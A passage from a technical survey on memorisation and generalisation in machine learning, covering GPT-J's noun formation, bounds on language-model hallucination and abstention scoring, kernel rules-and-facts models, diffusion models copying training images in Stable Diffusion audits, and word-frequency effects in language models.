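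Hofmann and colleagues studied GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public, so they could fit two simpler programs to the same adjectives and nouns. The first, the rule program that had outperformed the past-tense network, applies the most reliable rule that fits a new word. The second stores every adjective with its noun and picks the ending whose stored adjectives are, in total, most similar to the new word. They ran each program in two versions, one counting every word once and the other counting every occurrence. They then invented 50 adjectives for each ending, checked that none occurred in the training text, and measured how often each program chose the same noun as GPT-J.

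| Ending (invented example) | Rules, words | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, words | Analogy, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* (*tegornable*) | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* (*friquish*) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* (*cormasive*) | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* (*momogorous*) | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The programs can form different nouns from the invented adjective *pepulative*. The most reliable rule for words ending in *-tive* gives *pepulativity*. But among the closest stored words, *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times and *manipulativity* only 26 times, so an analogy that counts every occurrence gives *pepulativeness*, which GPT-J also preferred.

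Analogy over occurrences matched GPT-J best for both variable endings, but the evidence is weaker for *-ive* than for *-ous*, because its lead over the rule program that counted occurrences was not statistically significant for *-ive*. Even the best program predicted only about 70% of GPT-J's choices between two options, which leaves much of the model's behaviour with these words unexplained.

Word frequency provided a second test. In the strict version of the two-mechanism theory, the mind does not store regular forms, because the rule can always produce them. How often *selfishness* occurs should then make no difference to a speaker's confidence in it. Hofmann and colleagues took nouns that occur in the training text with only one of the two endings, *-ity* or *-ness*, and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that ending. For all ten adjective endings tested, the preference was stronger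 for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for nouns that occurred at most ten times. The difference was greatest for the adjective endings that vary most between *-ity* and *-ness*. This would be expected if the model combines its memory of a word with the behaviour of similar words, because a stronger memory adds little when the similar words all agree.

The same process may explain why so many irregular verbs are common. In the 2024 preprint of the study, Hofmann and colleagues point out that *say* and *take* have kept their old past tenses, while rarer verbs such as *writhe* and *flay* have become regular. Speakers hear *took* often enough to remember it, but they tend to work out the past tense of a rare verb from similar verbs.

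Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not use a rule for any of the ten endings, but the frequency test does not quite establish this. Training on text raises the probability of any word that occurs often, so the frequency effect shows that the model has stored regular nouns. A model that also had a rule for new nouns could produce the same effect. The invented adjectives are better evidence against rules, but the margins there were small.

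Twenty-two native speakers also chose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. The analogy program that counted every word once agreed with them most often, on 76% of *-ive* words and 64% of *-ous* words. GPT-J agreed with them on 63% and 50%, and the larger GPT-4 on only 44% and 40%. People seem to go by how many different words follow a pattern, while these models give a lot of weight to a single common word. According to *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2026), models' accuracy on invented words depends more on how many people speak a language than on how complex its grammar is, which also suggests that the amount of text matters more than the difficulty of the rules.

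### Estimating how many birthdays are missing

Unlike *pepulative*, which resembles other adjectives, a stranger's name gives no clue to their birthday. How often a model will have to guess depends on how often people ask about someone who is missing from its training text. The Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates that frequency from the text itself.

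Suppose a text mentions birthdays 20 times: Einstein's eight times, an actor's four times, those of two politicians twice each, and those of four people with short obituaries once each. If we remove one mention at random, the same person will appear among the other 19 unless the mention came from one of the four obituaries, which has a 20% chance. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore that 20% of further mentions will concern people who are not yet in the text. This estimate uses the share of mentions that concern people who appear only once (4 of 20), not the share of people who appear only once (4 of 8).

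With 20 mentions, the estimate can be far off. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) gives an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of mentions. With a million mentions, the estimate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true share in at least 99% of samples.

### From classifying statements to generating them

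A model that has not learned a person's birthday could still avoid a false answer by not answering. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that has only learned to predict text tends to give a date anyway. The *Nature* article revises the argument of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

They compare generating statements with an easier task, telling valid statements from false ones. Let *V* be the set of valid statements, *E* the set of plausible but false ones, and |*V*| and |*E*| their sizes. The training text contains only valid statements, with frequencies *p*, and the model generates statements with probabilities *q*. For the classification test, half of the examples come from the training source and half are false statements drawn evenly from *E*. Any language model can serve as a classifier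 by accepting a statement when *q* is above 1/|*E*| and rejecting it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The generation error is the total probability that the model gives to false statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that *p* and *q* assign to the statements the classifier accepts.

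The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, but the statement makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error. If the classifier rejects valid statements that make up a share *b* of the training source, they add *b*/2 to the classification error. A calibrated model gives all the rejected statements, valid and false, a total probability within *δ* of *b*. Each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the valid ones account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the total, and false statements account for the rest.

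For a single person whose birthday is unknown, the bound is almost exact. One date is valid and 364 are false, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its error is 1/2 because the valid date makes up half of the test, and *δ* is zero because the classifier accepts nothing. The inequality gives a generation error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual error is 364/365, or 99.726%.

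### The bound for facts that appear once

To extend this to a whole training text, Kalai and colleagues use the fact that training cannot depend on a birthday that the text never gives. One can therefore imagine drawing the missing birthdays at random after training has finished. Whatever the classifier has decided about these people's dates, its average error on them is then one half. Twice the classification error is thus at least about the share of questions that concern missing people, and the Good–Turing method estimates this share by the singleton rate *s*, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. For *N* training examples, the result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

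generation error ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to one question, or 364 for birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in a training text appear exactly once, the model should give a false birthday at least 20% of the time, apart from the correction terms. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the corrections come to about one percentage point and the guaranteed error is 19%. With a million, they come to about 12 points and the guarantee falls to 8%.

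A model can store the birthdays of people who appear once perfectly, so its errors need not concern them. The singleton rate only estimates how many people are missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues describe a learner that nearly achieves the bound. It stores every birthday it has seen and, for anyone else, either abstains or picks a date at random.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, and that each question has one correct answer, which no other answer helps to predict and which can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains mistakes or facts have several wordings. The bound is also weak unless *δ* is small. Using the same reasoning as Błasiok and colleagues, they argue that *δ* should be small because otherwise rescaling the probabilities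 of all accepted statements together would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are well calibrated supports this.

Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theorem, from 2024, did not include "I don't know" as a possible answer. The later version counts it as valid, but a model that imitates its training text gives this answer only about as often as it appears there. Suppose 90% of such questions in the text get a specific answer and the other 10% get "I don't know". A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and this is consistent with the bound because the model's *δ* is 0.9, which is large enough that the bound no longer requires errors.

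A model can make false statements because it cannot represent a pattern, as well as because it lacks facts. For example, one that predicts each word from the previous two cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" at the start of the sentence is not one of those two words. If both sentences are equally common, it errs at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a similar weakness explains why language models have often invented books and articles, since most publications appear in many places and their singleton rate should therefore be low.

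In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how false statements relate to calibration and to singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data. They trained n-gram models on 10,000 statements about films, each giving two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often the facts were repeated. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the rate of false statements to stay below the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, as expected if calibration is part of the cause.

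### Why models guess when they could abstain

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that only base models will always make things up, though some readers have taken such theorems to apply to all language models. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which answers "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. Its *δ* would be large because it would no longer match the frequencies of any text. OpenAI's summary of the paper also says that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

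Developers train base models further, often to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers persist because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only help. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, but when both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

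In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models to show how scoring affects which methods developers adopt. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The researchers scored the results once with no penalty for errors and once with a one-point penalty. They also repeated the test with the scoring rule stated in the question. When the stated rule had no penalty, abstaining had no benefit, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

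| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

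The safeguard lowered every model's score when the rule was unstated and there was no penalty, as in most tests. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, even though it reduced false answers. It helped every model in the other three columns.

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer also let it adjust how often it abstained. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. All four models abstained more as this threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the safeguard, so it would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also limited in practice, because people who ask a chatbot a question rarely state how much a mistake would matter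 to them.

### One network for rules and facts

The past-tense debate was about whether one network can both follow a rule and remember exceptions. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová give a mathematical answer for simple learners. Each input *x* is a list of *d* random numbers. With probability 1 − *ε*, its label follows a "teacher" rule. The rule multiplies each number by a hidden weight and adds the results, giving +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. With probability *ε*, the label is set by a coin toss and stands for a fact.

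The learner cannot distinguish the coin tosses from label noise, but the researchers score it differently. They measure how often it breaks the rule on new inputs, as usual, and also how often it fails to return the recorded label for a fact it has seen. A learner that filters out the coin tosses as noise does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

A linear classifier, which has the same form as the teacher, cannot do well on both the rule and the facts. If it found the teacher's exact weights, it would be right about the facts only half the time. Kernel methods can do better because their measure of similarity has a linear part and a non-linear part. In a simple case, the similarity of two inputs is *μ*₁²*ρ* + *μ*⋆²*ρ*², where *ρ* is their normalised overlap and the coefficients set the strength of each part. Two random inputs with 10,000 numbers each typically have an overlap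 of about 0.01, so *ρ*² is about 0.0001 and the squared term is very small. When an input is compared with itself, *ρ* is 1 and the squared term equals *μ*⋆². The learner can therefore use the linear part for the rule and the non-linear part to correct its answer for one stored input, with almost no effect on the others.

Any such method with a non-linear part can store all the facts if nothing penalises large weights. Whether it also applies the rule well depends on the balance between the two parts. For learners that minimise squared error, Farné and colleagues found the best ratio exactly:

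*μ*₁/*μ*⋆ = (π/(2(1 − *ε*)²) − 1)^(−1/2).

This gives 1.03 when a tenth of the labels are facts and 0.44 when half are, so the non-linear part must be stronger when there are more facts. At the best ratio, the learner stores every fact and applies the rule as well as any method of this type can. Below that ratio, it still stores the facts but applies the rule less well. Above it, the learner has to forget some facts to apply the rule as well as possible. In one case with a tenth of the labels random and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the learner stored every fact and had an error of 20.8% on the rule, compared with the 20.1% that was the lowest any learner could achieve on the same data.

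These methods fall further behind the optimum as the number of examples, n, grows. Their error on the rule shrinks as 1/√n, while the lowest possible error shrinks as 1/n, so a hundred times more data divides their error by 10 and the lowest possible error by 100. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match the faster rate and still remember the facts.

They then tried a version of the task with CIFAR-10 photographs. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were 1,228 cars with random labels, a fifth of the 6,144 training images. They trained networks on this mixture, froze all the layers except the last, and refitted the last layer with different penalties on large weights. For each network, they checked how many car labels it reproduced at the penalty that worked best on new cats and dogs. A network with random, untrained weights in its earlier layers got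 many of them wrong. A trained two-layer network got fewer wrong, and a trained four-layer network reproduced them all.

Training can therefore produce internal features that serve both purposes, though Farné and colleagues do not know how, or whether depth is the reason. The photographs were easier than verbs in one respect. All the images with labels to memorise showed cars and all the rule-following images showed animals, so the picture indicated which kind of label applied, whereas nothing in the sound of *take* shows that its past tense is not *taked*. The test for facts also used only cars that the network had seen. Perfect recall of their labels would not reduce the errors that Kalai and colleagues describe, which concern facts missing from the training text.

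### Why rare examples are worth storing

Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that the most accurate learners often have to store facts that appear only once, even though this may look like wasting capacity or fitting noise. He counts a training example as memorised if the learner is much more likely to give its label after training with that example than without it.

In Feldman's model, the data consist of many small groups, such as photographs of one unusual kind of truck. The frequencies of the groups have a long tail, meaning that a few groups are common and many are rare. Suppose that a training set of *n* examples contains one member of some group. The group may be so rare that it will never occur again, or it may make up about 1/*n* of the data and happen to have appeared once. One example is not enough to determine which. If the learner fails to fit the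 example, it will probably get every later member of the group wrong. Feldman proves that the expected loss of accuracy is at least the number of these single examples that the learner fails to fit, times the average frequency of a group that has appeared once. With a long tail, this average is of the order of 1/*n*, and there are many such groups, so the losses add up.

The birthday count shows how large the effect can be. If we again remove one of the 20 mentions, the same person appears exactly once among the other 19 only when the removed mention belongs to one of the two politicians, which is true of 4 of the 20 mentions. People whose birthday the text gives once should therefore account for about 20% of further mentions. A learner that did not store single mentions would get nearly all of these wrong, in addition to the 20% about people who are not in the text.

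Experiments with images support the argument. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated how each training image affects the answers for each test image. Many memorised images improved accuracy on test images that looked very much like them. The benefit depends on the labels being mostly right. A learner that stores verb forms after one example will get *forsook* right but will also repeat misprints, because it cannot tell the two apart from a single example.

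## Why image generators produce new images instead of copies

A model that answers questions about birthdays has to store examples, but an image generator that only returned its training images would be of little use. Most image generators are diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from pictures. If such a network reached the lowest possible loss on its training images, it could generate only those images. Most of the images these models generate are new, so to explain them we need to explain how the networks fall short of the lowest possible loss.

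### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to every pixel of an image and have the network estimate the original. The noise ranges from barely visible to strong enough to hide the image completely. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the original, averaged over many images and noise levels.

Several originals could have led to the same noisy image. The estimate that minimises squared error is the average of those originals, each weighted by its probability given the noisy image. The network therefore learns only an average, rather than the probability of each outcome as it would with cross-entropy, but the conditional frequencies in the data still determine the best answer.

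Generation starts from pure noise. The network's first estimate is a blur, because almost any training image could lie under that much noise. The program moves the noisy image part of the way towards the estimate, then runs the network again at a lower noise level. Fewer originals are now plausible, so the estimate is sharper. After perhaps 50 or 100 steps, no noise is left.

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) explains why this leads to realistic images. For a noisy image *y* with noise level *σ* and best estimate *D*(*y*) of the clean image, (*D*(*y*) − *y*)/*σ*² is the slope of the log probability of *y* among noisy images, so a step towards *D*(*y*) leads to more probable images. If the estimates are optimal at every noise level, the generated images have the same distribution as the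 source.

### What the exact optimum would generate

During training, however, the only source is the finite training set. With *n* training images *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, all equally frequent, Bayes' theorem gives the best estimate as

*D*(*y*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = exp(−|*y* − *x*ᵢ|²/2*σ*²) / Σⱼ exp(−|*y* − *x*ⱼ|²/2*σ*²).

The weight *w*ᵢ is the probability that the noisy image came from training image *i*. When *σ* is large, the weights are nearly equal, so the estimate is close to the average of the whole training set. As *σ* approaches zero, even small differences in distance produce large differences in weight, and the weight of the nearest training image approaches 1. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this as a feedback loop in which moving closer to one training image increases that image's weight in the estimate, which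 pulls the sample closer still.

A training set of two one-pixel images, with values −1 and 1, is enough to show this. The formula then reduces to *D*(*y*) = tanh(*y*/*σ*²), an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that gets steeper as the noise falls. In a standard version of the procedure, halving the noise level moves the sample halfway to the estimate. The table shows how a sample that starts at 0.60 changes.

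| Noise level | Current value | Weight of the point at 1 | Estimate | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 57% | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 68% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Further halvings bring the sample to 0.91, 0.95 and finally 1. Any sample that starts below zero ends at −1.

Now suppose that a network has learned a smoother function, which returns roughly the value it receives at noise levels of 0.5 and below. The sample would stay near 0.37, a value found in neither training image. The network's training loss would be higher, with a squared error of about 0.06 at a noise level of 0.25, compared with 0.0001 for the exact optimum. The network has generalised from two examples if the source produces every value between −1 and 1, but it has made a mistake if the source produces only −1 and 1.

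Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that a model at the exact optimum would keep reproducing its training images unless their number grew exponentially with the number of pixels. Real generators stop copying with far fewer images.

### Two networks trained on different faces

When researchers reported in 2023 that diffusion models could reproduce training images, it was unclear whether the models had learned anything more general. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this by removing duplicates from a collection of celebrity faces and training two networks on separate parts of it. They then had both networks generate images from the same noise.

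With up to 100 training images each, the two networks generated near copies of their own examples, so their outputs differed from each other. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images with some regions distorted. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the images in either training set. By contrast, Attri and Guth's classifiers, trained on the same images with random labels, disagreed about new images.

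Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as this independence from the particular training set. Two networks with the same inductive bias could agree on something false, so the experiment does not show that they had found the true distribution of faces. To examine the bias, the researchers analysed which parts of a noisy image the networks kept, and found mostly wave-like patterns that followed the contours and filled the smooth regions. The networks kept some of these patterns even after training on artificial images for which the best denoiser would have removed them. The preference therefore comes at least partly from the network, and it happens to suit photographs.

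### Good images first, copies later

The network in the faces experiment could have stored its examples, since it did so when there were only 100. Bonnaire and colleagues found that training time matters. They trained networks with four million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity faces, reduced to 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images, and generated 10,000 images at various points during training. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

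Image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. The network began copying training images after about 300 steps per image, or about 300,000 steps for a thousand faces and three million for ten thousand. The period in which it generates good, new images therefore grows with the dataset. By these figures, with fewer than about 330 faces, copying would begin before the images are good.

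Each step used a batch of 512 images, or the whole training set if that was smaller. For the larger sets, training had therefore used each face about 150,000 times when copying began, regardless of how many faces there were. Repetition doesn't seem to be the cause, however. Bonnaire and colleagues also ran training with every image in every step, so that at any given step each image had been repeated equally often, whatever the size of the set. Larger sets still delayed copying in proportion to their size.

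In Bonnaire and colleagues' explanation, the exact denoiser for a training set combines a smooth part, close to the best denoiser for the source, with a rapidly varying part that depends on the individual images. In the two-point example, the rapidly varying part is the curve's steep rise near zero. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first. With more training images, the exact denoiser becomes more irregular at low noise, and gradient descent takes longer to fit it. Bonnaire and colleagues derived both timescales for a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed, which is much simpler than the networks in their experiments.

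They also distinguish this effect of timing from a limit on capacity. Once the training set is large enough, a network of a given size cannot represent the exact denoiser, so no amount of training makes it copy. With a training set of intermediate size, the network can copy but hasn't yet learned to. In tests on networks with 1 million to 16 million weights, making the network wider shortened the time it took to produce good images and the time it took to start copying by the same factor.

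In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) ran a rough check on different pictures. They trained networks with 3.9 million weights on parts of CIFAR-10 and generated 500 images from each. They called a generated image a copy if its distance to a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.

| Training images | Training steps | Copies among 500 images | Different training images copied |
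|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 24 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

Copying fell sharply as the training set grew, and training three times longer brought some of it back. The network trained on 500 images started copying sooner than a rule of 300 steps per image would predict, and that number would probably differ for another dataset.

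In the period between producing good images and copying, a generator can already stay too close to its training images. Engineers often stop training when the loss on unseen images is lowest, assuming that harmful memorisation starts after that. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained the same network on two separate datasets and compared the generated images with each other and with the training images. They found a phase in which the loss on unseen images was still falling but the generated images were already unusually close to the training data. They suggest that networks first learn coarse structure, which is the same for any sample from the source, and then finer features that depend increasingly on individual examples. Stopping at the lowest test loss may therefore not be enough to protect private training images.

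### Pictures assembled from patches

Timing explains when a network generates new images, but not which ones. Kamb and Ganguli derived which images convolutional networks generate. These networks process every part of a picture with the same weights, and they have two relevant properties. The first is locality, meaning that the network adjusts each pixel using only a window of pixels around it. The second is translational equivariance, meaning that if the input picture shifts to the left, the output shifts with it, so the network treats all positions alike.

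Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser that has both properties. Like the exact optimum, it computes a weighted average, but it compares patches instead of whole images. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding window with every patch of the same size, from every position in every training image. Its estimate is the average of those patches' central pixels, weighted by how well each patch matches. As the noise falls, all the weight shifts to one patch, just as it shifted to one image before. But pixels far apart can get their values from different training images.

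The local denoiser produces a mosaic in which every pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. If the training set is one all-black image and one all-white image, and the windows are three by three pixels, the exact optimum can generate only those two images. The local denoiser can generate any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. Vertical stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, because each pixel shares its colour with five of its eight neighbours, but stripes one pixel wide do not. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

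This theory predicts individual outputs. Kamb and Ganguli trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces, then gave each network and the formula the same starting noise. The median *r*² between predicted and generated pixel values was about 0.9 or higher on all four datasets, where 1 would be a perfect match. The formula needs no training, but they had to calibrate its window size against the trained networks, because the window shrinks during generation from much of the picture to less than about five pixels.

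The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. These mistakes happen because the windows late in generation are too small for one part of the picture to affect whether a distant part becomes another leg or sleeve.

Locality does not prevent all of these networks from copying. The U-Net, a common design for diffusion models, can combine information from the whole picture, and U-Nets copied the small training sets used by Bonnaire and colleagues and by Majhi and Bagchi. On faces, the formula predicted the U-Net's output better when it took patches only from the same position, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places throughout the dataset. The two explanations are compatible if such a network easily learns to work locally but would reach the exact denoiser with enough training on few enough images.

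Many generators also include attention layers, which directly connect distant parts of a picture. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the local formula predicted the output with a median *r*² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that replays training images. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a coherent object. Kamb and Ganguli have no theory of how it does this, and large commercial generators depend on this kind of coherence.

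### What is new in a new image

In the local theory, every pixel of a generated image comes from some training image, but the combination can be far from all of them. The smooth denoiser on the line produced another kind of novelty, a value between two examples. Neither kind requires the network to have learned a rule about what trousers are, so an image can be new and still show trousers with three legs.

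Another way to measure novelty is to check whether an image depends on any particular training example. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) uses a generator made of many components trained on different, overlapping parts of the data. To find out what the generator would have produced without a given image, Dai and Gifford switched off every component trained on that image and ran the rest from the same noise. They tested 24 generators trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, removing one image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist at a time.

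The larger the training set, the less the removal of any single image could change a generated image. In one set of tests on black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed identical in every pixel, whichever part of the data was missing. Training 1,280 small networks from scratch, each without one image, confirmed the trend. The effect also shrank with larger training sets when Dai and Gifford removed a fixed share of the data instead of a single image. These generators seem to depend mainly on patterns that many images share.

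An image that doesn't depend on any one training example can still be a copy. If a photograph occurs a hundred times in the training set, the generator may reproduce it perfectly, and removing one of those hundred copies would make no difference. Diario TI's *Los modelos de difusión pierden trazabilidad individual al ampliar sus datos* also reports the researchers' statement that some outputs may remain traceable to one source even when the training set is large.

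None of these experiments tests how a network handles inputs outside the support. A new face from a network trained on faces is like the number 65 in the divisibility example, because the source could have produced it but the training set did not contain it. The trousers with three legs are outside the support, but only because the network failed to follow a pattern that held throughout its training data. A generator that followed the local formula could put a sleeve in a new place, but it could not produce a colour or texture that no training patch contains.

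### Copying in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators with openly available weights, was trained on a huge collection of captioned images from the web. The arguments above imply that it should hardly ever copy those images, and for most captions it doesn't. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) describes the best-known search for copies, from 2023. Researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures for each. Among these 175 million pictures, they confirmed copies of 94 training images by a strict criterion, and of 109 when they also checked by eye.

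Audits from 2026 reach different conclusions depending on what they examine. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) checked about 2,500 images from Stable Diffusion and found none whose similarity to a training image exceeded the 99th percentile of similarity between independent human artworks. A sample of that size could easily miss copying that occurs with only a few captions.

Majhi and Bagchi instead used 1,826 prompts already known to trigger copying in version 1.4, linked to 61 training images that are still online. Only 39 of the resulting pictures, or 2.1%, matched a training image almost pixel for pixel. Most of the others that resembled one had the same layout but different details. Pictures generated from ordinary captions also somewhat resemble their source images, because the captions describe them, so the researchers used such pictures as a baseline for deciding how much resemblance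 counts as copying. Judged by the typical picture for each training image, the model reproduced 36 of the 61, with at most 5% of these findings expected to be false. Judged by the closest match among 12 pictures, it reproduced about 46.

Checks of whole images can also miss cases where only a single region is copied. Di, Lu and colleagues, in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, separated the foreground of each generated image from its background and found more memorisation than earlier methods had detected.

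The copied images tend to occur many times on the web. Sharma and Martiniani repeatedly added noise to a picture and had version 1.4 remove it, without any prompt. The sequence often settled on one scene, and in one case it stayed on a room with a yellow chair for over 2,000 rounds. Online shops use this room as a template and paste different artworks onto its wall. Removing exact duplicates from the training data would not remove such a template, because each version differs slightly. *Low Resource Reconstruction Attacks Through Benign Prompts* (2025) therefore argues that engineers should treat repeated layouts as duplicates too.

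Copying of this sort happens partly because the generator reproduces images as often as they occur in its source. If a shop template makes up one in 100,000 images on the web, a generator that matched the source exactly would produce it once in 100,000 pictures. Captions can make copies far more likely. A stock photograph may be the only image with its exact caption, so the training set for that prompt is in effect very small. Earlier work that Sharma and Martiniani cite found that copying is much less frequent in generators that take no text. In Majhi and Bagchi's tests, inserting four random words into each prompt reduced the number of typically reproduced images from 36 to 11.

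The same audit found that later models still reproduce some of these images. Version 1.5, which continued the training of version 1.4, reproduced 35 of the 61, and a community model built on version 1.5 reproduced 30. These are all older open models. The counts cannot be applied to closed generators, because the audit requires the training images for comparison and the companies behind those generators generally do not publish them.

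## How word frequencies in the training text show in language models' answers

The training pictures that Stable Diffusion copies are mostly ones that occur many times on the web. Language models also learn from data in which some words, phrases and tasks are far more common than others, and cross-entropy training pushes the models' probabilities towards those frequencies. A model should follow them if it only has to predict text, but doing so can cause errors when a question has a single correct answer, because how common that answer is should then make no difference.

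### From single words to longer phrases

A model can lower its loss just by learning how often each word occurs. Suppose "York" makes up one in 10,000 words of a text but a quarter of the words that come after "New". When "York" follows "New", a model that knows only single-word frequencies has a loss of −ln 0.0001, or 9.21 nats, while a model that also uses the previous word has a loss of −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats. Runs of three, four or five words can improve predictions further, but each particular run is rarer, so the model has fewer chances to learn it.

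Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed this process in more than 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights from different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights and used the transformer, Mamba or RWKV design. The researchers recorded the probability that each checkpoint gave to each of over 110,000 words from web sentences that none of the models had trained on.

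They then tried to reproduce the logarithms of these probabilities with a weighted sum of three simple measures. The first was how often the word occurs in the training text. The second was how often it follows the four words before it, or a shorter run of those words when the full run never occurs. The third was how close the word is in meaning to the earlier part of the sentence, which they calculated with a separate program that represents words as lists of numbers.

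Every model went through the same phases, though at different times. At first, its probabilities grew closer to single-word frequencies. Then the influence of single-word frequencies fell while that of five-word runs rose sharply, and finally both levelled off. The correlations with runs of two, three, four and five words peaked one after another. The correlations with short runs fell further in larger models than in smaller ones.

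The three measures together explained the most variance in the words' log probabilities early in training, when single-word frequencies had their greatest influence. At this peak they explained between 86% and 98%, depending on the model. The share then dropped steeply but stayed above 50% to the end of training, even in the largest models.

Michaelov and colleagues discuss two studies from 2024 that found similar patterns. Belrose and colleagues compared models' predictions with those based on counts of single words and word pairs, and found that the models' predictions first moved closer to the count-based ones and later moved away from them. Nguyen looked for an n-gram rule that gave the same most likely next word as the model, and found one in up to 68–79% of cases, depending on the dataset and the procedure. This is a looser explanation than a single weighting of three measures for all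 words, because Nguyen could choose a different rule for each word.

### Word probabilities and abilities

Even a perfect predictor would give common words higher probabilities on average, since they are more likely to come next. Its outputs would therefore correlate with word counts, however it arrived at them. So word counts can explain half the variance in a model's word probabilities without explaining half of what the model can do.

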